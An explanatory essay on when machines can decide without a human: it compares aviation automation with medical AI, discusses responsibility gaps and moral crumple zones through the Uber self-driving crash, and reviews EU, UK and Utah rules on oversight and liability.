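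Its first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed itself near Denver. The system had taken over automatically after the aircraft lost cabin pressure. Its radio messages reported an incapacitated pilot, but the operator later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. They chose to leave the system on because they were flying in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had fallen.

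The landing showed that the system could work outside a test, but one success is little evidence of how reliable it is. The case for it rests mainly on how bad the alternative is. If the only pilot is unconscious, even a system that failed one time in ten would usually save the people on board. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a system meant to replace a healthy pilot on every flight.

### EASA's levels for AI

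The Airbus limits and Garmin's system follow rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning is harder to certify because the system's behaviour depends on the data that trained it. EASA (2026) sorts AI in aviation into four levels, and EASA's 2024 guidance divides the highest in two:

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Doesn't interact with it directly |
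| 1 | Gives information or advice | Decides, and carries out every action |
| 2 | Can choose and carry out actions | Oversees the AI and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Has no part |

The person remains accountable at levels 1 and 2. According to the 2024 guidance, level 3 needs separate thought because authority passes to the machine.

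A system's level describes its authority, but EASA also considers how much harm a failure could do. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA would initially accept machine learning only in components outside the two most critical categories. Even an AI that only advises the pilot could therefore be unacceptable if a wrong answer might destroy the aircraft.

EASA is still developing its rules. In November 2025, it proposed general standards for AI that assists or works with people. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that a second proposal will apply them to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that covers level 3 for the first time, including operations where the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

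For now, developers mostly aim to assist pilots rather than replace them. Ryan describes a cockpit program that helps crews compare options and spot uncertainty, and its maker says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Pilots want to know how such programs reach their answers. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association's view that "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can follow, are unsuitable.

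### Aviation and medicine compared

Aviation and medicine differ in eight ways that affect whether a machine should work without a human. In the table, "stronger" means the feature strengthens the case for removing the human.

| | Aviation | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Stronger in sudden emergencies | Usually weaker |
| How soon and clearly errors show | Stronger | Usually weaker |
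| How standard the task is | Stronger | Weaker, except for narrow tasks |
| Whether the operator shares the danger | Weaker | Slightly stronger |
| Incident reporting | Stronger | Weaker |
| Certification | Stronger for systems that pass | Weaker for general-purpose AI |
| Consent and preferences | Stronger | Weaker |
| Harm of having no service | Usually weaker | Stronger |

A pilot may have only seconds to avoid the ground or another aircraft, so aviation gives machines authority in those moments. The need for a fast response then doesn't justify removing the pilot for hours of quiet cruising. Most medical decisions can wait for a doctor, although some emergencies can't.

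A bad landing is obvious at once, and flight recorders usually help investigators find the cause, whereas a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years. Fast, clear feedback makes it easier to establish whether a machine is good enough to work alone, but it also helps pilots notice and correct the machine's mistakes.

Two aircraft of the same type behave almost identically, while two patients with the same disease may not. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by doctors and Lufthansa flight safety staff, suggests that this difference helps explain why medicine has not matched aviation's safety gains. But some medical tasks are much more uniform than others. Photographs of retinas, for example, vary less than the complaints that patients bring to a general practice.

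A pilot who makes a fatal mistake usually dies with the passengers, so replacing the pilot removes someone with a strong personal reason to get things right. Doctors rarely share their patients' danger. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because the crews in the accidents described earlier had the same personal reason and it did not prevent those accidents.

**Incident reporting.** A machine is safer to use alone if people learn of its failures quickly. Aviation has a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without punishment, and strong central bodies that act on what they learn. Medicine has copied some of this, but Ong and colleagues note that its equivalent bodies may be more fragmented or have less money. Aviation's reporting isn't perfect, since pilots in the fatigue survey raised concerns about how airlines handle fatigue reports.

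Regulators approve automatic landing for stated conditions, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it outside them. This approval gives people good reason to rely on it within those limits. Regulators have approved some medical AI for similarly narrow uses, such as eye screening. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative AI can work within such clear boundaries.

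Passengers on a flight all want to arrive safely, so an automated system's goal is fairly clear. Two patients with the same diagnosis may reasonably want different treatments, so someone has to find out what each prefers. Ong and colleagues also cite a large international survey in which patients preferred doctors to lead when AI is involved in a diagnosis. But a patient can choose an AI's answer without affecting anyone else, whereas a passenger can't choose a single-pilot flight without choosing it for everyone on board.

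If an airline can't find a second pilot, it can cancel the flight, which is inconvenient but safe. A patient who can't find a doctor may go blind or die. The harm of going without care is a strong reason to accept an imperfect machine in medicine. In aviation, a similar reason exists only when the pilot can no longer fly.

### Where the autopilot comparison fails

In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, Lazarus (2026) responds to a doctor whose flight landed automatically in thick fog and who wondered how long it would be before medicine handled its "trickiest diagnosis" the same way. Lazarus, also a doctor, calls the comparison dangerous. Automatic landing has a narrow purpose, a fixed runway and predictable physics, while in a hard medical case the facts are ambiguous and people may disagree about the goal. He adds that airlines use automatic landing for less than 1% of landings and that pilots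 supervise it throughout.

Automatic landing is a poor model for the hardest diagnoses. Fog makes landing difficult for pilots because they need to see the runway, but a machine that follows a radio signal doesn't. A diagnosis may be hard because the necessary information is missing, which makes it hard for a machine too.

But medicine does have some moments at which the human should step aside entirely, although Lazarus says it has none. Some clinics already screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review. This screening has a narrow purpose, a standard input and a fixed question, much like automatic landing. The comparison with aviation therefore works for some routine tasks, though not for the difficult cases that inspired it.

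### What medicine can borrow

Ong and colleagues think medicine should copy the way aviation maintains its pilots' skills. Doctors would do a minimum amount of work without AI, just as pilots practise flying by hand in easy conditions. Hospitals would also measure how well doctors perform without AI, because they can't detect a loss of skill without a baseline. Trainees might not be allowed to use AI until they have basic clinical skills.

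They also recommend simulator sessions in which the AI fails, so that doctors learn when to trust it and when to override it. European rules require airline pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Some eye surgeons rehearse a rare complication of cataract surgery, but such drills are seldom regular or compulsory. Hospitals could also switch off the AI without warning to see how well staff cope, but only in cases where this doesn't put patients at risk.

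Another aviation rule would be harder to apply in medicine. Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing are supposed to reduce it step by step, or turn it off and fly by hand until they understand it again. A doctor can easily ignore an AI's advice on one patient, but a hospital that has cut its staff because AI reads most of the scans may no longer have enough people to read the scans without it.

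Ong and colleagues present AI as a "digital copilot", with the doctor in command. They argue that aviation became safer by defining the role of humans in complex systems, not by replacing them. Aviation's record supports training people to work with machines, but it doesn't show that a human belongs in every decision. Some of the safety gains came from leaving less to people's judgement. For example, pilots must normally follow advisories from TCAS, which warns of collisions with other aircraft, and automatic ground collision avoidance briefly takes control if a pilot doesn't respond to its warning. Ong and colleagues also argue from experience and don't test whether their proposals would improve patients' health.

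### Why medicine may drop a check first

Aviation looks easier to automate than medicine in most of these respects. Yet airlines still have two pilots on every flight, while medicine has begun to let machines make some routine decisions without review.

Aviation keeps its pilots partly because it can't divide up a flight the way a medical service can divide its work by patient. A screening program can clear one person and send the next to a specialist, who may see them a week later. Problems in flight can't wait, so if a flight might need a pilot at any point, one has to be on board the whole time. Medicine can therefore remove humans from easy cases and keep them for hard ones, while an airline has to pay the pilot for the easy hours too.

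A machine that replaced a pilot, even just for the cruise, would have to deal with problems such as a sick passenger, smoke from an unknown source or a closed airport. A machine that takes control for only a few seconds can leave these problems to the pilot, who is still there.

The second pilot's job also differs from that of a doctor who reviews an AI, because much of the second pilot's job is to check the first pilot and take over if necessary. The closest medical equivalent is the second radiologist's reading of a mammogram. The MASAI trial dropped this second reading for most women but kept the first.

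MASAI could test this change directly because cancers that screening misses are common enough to count in a trial of about 106,000 women. Airline crashes are far too rare for a similar trial. Suppose there is one fatal accident in every five million flights, and removing the second pilot doubles the rate. A trial would need about 118 million flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Airlines operate about 40 million flights a year worldwide, so the trial would take roughly six years even if every flight took part. If the rate did double, the change would cause dozens or more additional deaths during the trial.

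Aviation therefore has to draw evidence from events more common than crashes. EASA's plan to try new technology in two-pilot cockpits makes this possible. For example, an incapacity monitor could run for years in cockpits that still have two pilots, while researchers compare its alarms with what the other pilot noticed.

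## Who answers for a decision no human made

If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, the patient can ask for an explanation, complain to a licensing board or sue. If a machine renews a prescription and no doctor sees it, no person made that particular decision. Some people object to machine control for this reason, even when the machine is more accurate.

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and the objection applies to some more than others. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter on AI ethics, illustrates three with a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she tripped, she caused the deaths but isn't to blame. If she dropped it on purpose, she is morally responsible, and others may fairly condemn or punish her. She also has a duty to keep the laboratory safe, whether or not anything goes wrong. Responsibility can also mean legal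 liability, which can require people to pay for harm even when they aren't to blame.

A responsibility gap is about blame. A court can compensate the victim of a machine's mistake without finding anyone who deserves blame for it.

### Matthias's argument

The term probably comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
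2. With an ordinary machine, either the operator or the maker has this control. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, its owner is responsible. If it explodes, the maker is.
3. The maker of a learning machine can't predict what it will do, because it keeps changing after it leaves the factory. It also has to make some mistakes, because it learns by trial and error.
4. The operator often can't control it either, because it has more information than the operator or acts too fast.
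5. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that it would often be unjust to hold either the maker or the operator responsible. In one of his examples, a lift learns from the traffic in an office tower how to reduce waiting times. It leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, and nobody in the building told it to leave him there.

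The fourth step uses the same facts as the load and time tests, because whatever makes an operator a poor supervisor also makes it unfair to blame them when the machine goes wrong.

The third step fits many current systems less well. Companies often train and test a model before releasing it, and the released version doesn't learn while people use it. It can still surprise its makers. As Matthias points out, nobody can read what a neural network has learned, so engineers can only test it and infer the rest.

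A maker who can't predict a particular mistake may still know the overall risk very well. Suppose a company sells a program that it knows will get one decision in 1,000 wrong, and customers use it for a million decisions. The company can't name the people who will be harmed, but it knows there will be about 1,000 errors. People can fairly ask whether it was reasonable to sell the program knowing this.

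Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because it doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will work. That seems too quick, since people often blame each other for taking risks whose exact results they couldn't foresee. For example, they may blame a dog owner who didn't know whom the dog would bite. Matthias accepts that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, though not for what the lift then does.

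This leaves a smaller gap than Matthias's argument suggests. The gap covers cases in which the company tested the machine carefully, warned its customers and took a reasonable risk, and somebody still got hurt. Society already deals with harm that is nobody's fault by sharing the cost through insurance or taxes. Matthias mentions this himself, for a remote-controlled vehicle lost in a sandstorm on Mars.

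### Too many people to blame

One answer is that machines can't be responsible, so the people who make and use them must be. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* supports the claim about machines. It argues that blame and punishment make sense only for someone they can affect, and that current machines don't qualify. But *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out that ruling out machines doesn't settle which people are responsible, or whether they had enough control to be.

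Kiener (2025) argues that harm from AI usually involves an abundance of responsibility, because many people share it. The 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Belgium, which killed nearly 200 people, is a similar case without AI. A crew member slept while the doors were open, nobody checked them, and the designers had not given the captain a warning light. The difficulty of deciding how much blame each person deserves does not mean that nobody deserves any.

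The Boeing 737 MAX crashes resemble the ferry case more than Matthias's lift case, because several people's choices about the design and its safety assessment contributed to them.

Even when several people are responsible for a harm, it's possible that none of them will answer for it. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* lists four ways the law can produce a morally unsatisfying result. There may be nobody to hold liable, the law may hold the wrong person liable, several people may be liable, or several sets of rules may apply. In the last two cases, each party may escape liability by pointing to the others.

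Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because some choices are tragic, meaning that something valuable is lost whatever one decides. If two patients need the only free ventilator, a doctor who chooses between them may carry the guilt for years. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare the doctor that guilt, but it could also spare the hospital from explaining why it had only one ventilator. Danaher's argument therefore works best when the shortage was nobody's fault.

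### Control without a human in the decision

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) suggests designing systems so that the gap doesn't arise. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments supported it without agreeing on what it meant. The paper proposes two conditions that a system must meet to be under such control.

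The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The paper's example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It got the answers right, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf, because it was tracking the snow instead of the animal.

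The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

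Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that someone can be in control without being close to the result in time or space. They add that being in the loop is not enough, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little.

The American system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist's review is a good test case for the tracking condition. Its trial results suggest that it responds to the right facts most of the time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers must set a reasonable threshold for reliability. The system would still fail the condition if it were really responding to something irrelevant, such as the make of the camera.

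A system passes the tracing condition only if someone at the company or the clinic knows what it misses and accepts that patients may blame them for relying on it. If the engineers know its limits but leave them for the clinic to deal with, and the clinic's staff think it is nearly perfect, nobody meets both requirements and the system fails the condition. If someone does meet both, the system can pass even if no human takes part in individual decisions.

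Boeing's MCAS may have failed the same condition even though two pilots were in the cockpit. The engineers who understood the software relied on pilots to correct its failures, but the pilots may not have known it existed. Van den Hoven argues that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible, but pilots couldn't have checked MCAS if they didn't know about it.

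Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control and is plainly guilty. The tracking condition also leaves room for dispute about whose reasons count, since a clinic manager may care most about short queues while a patient cares most about keeping their sight.

Other writers use "meaningful human control" for a stricter rule. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, want humans to have final authority over crucial choices and would limit AI to a supporting role in high-risk operations. They also note that the term has no universally accepted definition. A law that required only "meaningful human control" would therefore leave unclear whether a clinic may screen eyes without a specialist's review.

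### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a human in the decision can create the opposite problem, in which someone with little control takes most of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447.

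*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in badly designed oversight of AI, which can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. To an outsider, a human still appears to be in charge.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is the best-known test of the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed her. Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the test operator, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, reconstructed the last few seconds:

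| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It changes its classification several times, between vehicle, bicycle and other |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent, and a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
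| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause to keep the car from braking violently for false alarms, but the system didn't warn the operator during the pause. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

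The car, travelling at about 44 mph, covered more than 100 metres between detecting Herzberg and hitting her. With its brakes fully on, a car at that speed can stop in about 30 metres. The system therefore had time to prevent the collision, but its designers had left emergencies to a person, and it gave that person 0.2 seconds' notice.

Vasquez could have prevented it too. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little to keep them attentive. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were Herzberg's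 crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

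The case only partly fits Elish's idea, because Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear duty and several seconds in which to act. But Uber had her watch a machine that rarely needed intervention, a job that people do badly. Uber also had far more control than she did over the software, the pause and the number of people in the car, yet only she, the person nearest the machine, was prosecuted. There was no responsibility gap here either, since several people and organisations could have prevented the death.

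### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people mostly can't do what is expected of them. He also argues that because the policies assume they can, a government can use a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the human as the safeguard.

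Suppose a city wants a program that recommends which families to investigate for child neglect, and critics show that it is often wrong. The city replies that a social worker will make every final decision. If the social worker follows nearly all the recommendations, this review changes few decisions, but promising it may be enough to get the program approved. If a recommendation turns out to be wrong, the city can then blame the social worker.

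Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the justification.

His first point has fairly good support from research, including the studies of judges using a bail algorithm and of testers approving an AI agent's commands. His second point is harder to test, because nobody knows how many of the algorithms would have gone ahead without a promise of human oversight. But the attitude he describes does exist, since IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who complained that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

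Green's remedy could also become a formality if agencies learn to write convincing justifications. Its advantage is that someone has to test the oversight before anyone relies on it. A simple test would be to plant errors and see whether the overseers catch them.

His argument also applies to some kinds of oversight more than others. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct single outputs in real time, developers who watch results over weeks and retrain the system, and compliance staff who enforce rules and contracts. A developer who looks at 10,000 decisions together can notice that the error rate has doubled, which a reviewer who sees them one at a time could easily miss. People can therefore still be responsible for how a system performs when nobody reviews its decisions in real time.

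### Europe's duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Article 14 requires a company that makes such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. The organisation that uses the system must assign people with the competence and authority to do this.

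The rule requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a person doesn't have to approve every decision. The exception is when a system identifies someone remotely, for example from camera footage. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

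Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak safeguard because training and instructions have not prevented the bias in experiments. The rule sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, so it doesn't require the kind of evidence Green wants.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

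A system on the market before those dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies update AI systems often, so how many stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Aviation is handled separately, and its regulators must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write new rules for AI that affects an aircraft's safety.

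### Making the manufacturer pay

The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless.

These rules counter Matthias's third step. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was safe enough. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, and for defects in updates that it controls. For compensation at least, manufacturers can therefore no longer rely much on the excuse that they could not predict what the machine would do.

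Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This is difficult for a patient suing over a program that nobody can fully explain, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court can presume a defect. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

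A wrong answer isn't necessarily a defect, however. A screening program that misses 13% of cases, as its maker said it would, may be as safe as the public is entitled to expect. A patient whose case it misses could then get no compensation, even though the maker knew it would miss some. A compensation fund for all victims would cover these patients, but these rules don't create one.

### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

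Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers blame as well as compensation. When the government decides whether to allow a type of car to drive itself, it must apply safety principles that call for such cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each type must have an authorised company that is responsible for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for its driving.

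If the car asks that person to take over, they must do so within a set time or lose their immunity. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance. People injured by the car can claim from its insurer under an earlier law, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Under these rules, a person who watched television while an authorised car drove itself would not be guilty of dangerous driving if it hit someone without warning. The rules would not have protected Vasquez, because she was supervising a test car that was not yet approved to drive itself. The law changes who is responsible once a regulator decides the car no longer needs watching. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in late 2027.

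The Act also makes it a crime to withhold or falsify safety information, with a more serious version for cases involving death or serious injury. It is fair to blame a company for this because people there choose what to tell the regulator, even though none of them chooses a particular swerve.

### Doctronic's terms of service

Contracts can undo some of this protection. In Utah, where Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, the company stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It also denied that using the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages for each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A patient hospitalized because of a wrong renewal could have faced a bill many times larger than the cap.

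In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice term without replacing it. For prescription renewals, it also proposed lifting the damages cap and removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship. It reasoned that the company was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement for which doctors can be sued.

The old terms are also hard to reconcile with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires someone to accept that others may fairly hold them responsible. Companies often write disclaimers that their staff don't take literally, so the terms don't prove that nobody at Doctronic felt responsible. But a state about to remove the doctor's approval has good reason to want someone's acceptance of responsibility in writing.

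The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems with it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello says courts haven't worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. The article also reports that Doctronic says it has an AI malpractice insurance policy, which it calls the first of its kind.

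*AI in Cardiac Imaging* sensibly proposes that liability should move from the clinician to the manufacturer as a system becomes more autonomous, provided that the clinician used it as intended. Doctors who approve every renewal, as in Doctronic's first stage, can reasonably share the liability. Once they review only a small sample, the company should carry nearly all of it. This would give the company a financial reason not to stop requiring doctors' approval too early.

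### Decisions that may need a human however accurate the machine

Better liability rules wouldn't satisfy people who think it is wrong in principle for a machine to make certain decisions. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.

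A human can oversee a system without making each decision. The Holy See has taken a stricter position on autonomous weapons. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, it holds that letting a machine control whether a human being lives or dies is wrong in itself, however advanced the machine is.

The philosopher Peter Asaro gives a secular argument for a similar conclusion in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). Killing someone in war can be lawful only if it isn't arbitrary. Asaro argues that this requires a person to have considered the reasons for using lethal force in that situation. A machine can match a target to a description but doesn't understand what it means to take a life, so it would kill arbitrarily even if it always chose the right target.

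The same reasoning could apply to prison sentences. A defendant may want to plead with someone who understands what losing ten years means and could be moved by the plea. Even a program that always reached the correct sentence would not give the defendant that.

Defenders of machine decisions can reply that a human considered the reasons earlier, when setting the rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a proposal of this kind, in which commanders follow strict targeting procedures before launching a weapon that then selects targets. They accept that human control could work this way in principle, but doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. How far this reply succeeds depends on how much a rule can anticipate. A rule can cover most of what matters about blood pressure tablets, but probably not about whom to kill in a crowded street.

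Another reply is that choosing a process with worse outcomes also wrongs people. Suppose human judges wrongly jail 300 of every 10,000 defendants, and a machine would wrongly jail 200. Insisting on human judges then means wrongly jailing 100 more people. Each of them could fairly object that a principle about how to decide was not worth their freedom.

The two groups would also contain different people. If the machine and the judges would both jail the same 80 people, the machine would jail another 120 whom the judges would have freed, and the judges would jail another 220 whom the machine would have freed. The 120 have a real complaint against the machine, but the larger group of 220 has the same complaint against the judges.

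The right to a human decision is hard to treat as absolute. A defendant who faced a 3% risk of wrongful jail from a judge and a 2% risk from a machine might reasonably choose the judge, to be heard by a person, but hardly anyone would accept a 30% risk for that. The right can be worth some loss of accuracy, and people can disagree about how much.

Requiring a human also burdens some people more than others. Matthias points out that requiring an expert to check a cancer-detecting program would defeat its purpose if the program was built for places without experts. Utah's policy office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults have no primary care provider. A rule that a patient's own doctor must approve each renewal would exclude them.

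The reply about worse outcomes depends on the machine being better, so it can't justify using one before there is good evidence that it is. The reply also works less well where people are owed a human hearing. A patient gets most of the benefit of an accurate diagnosis whoever makes it, but part of the purpose of a trial is for other people to hear the accused and give reasons for their decision.

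Sometimes a machine can decide first, for example on a loan application, and a person can hear any appeal. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. This costs much less than reviewing every case, and it directs human attention to people who think the machine is wrong. But it protects only those who know a decision was made, have the means to challenge it and can still benefit from a correction, which excludes anyone killed by an automated weapon.
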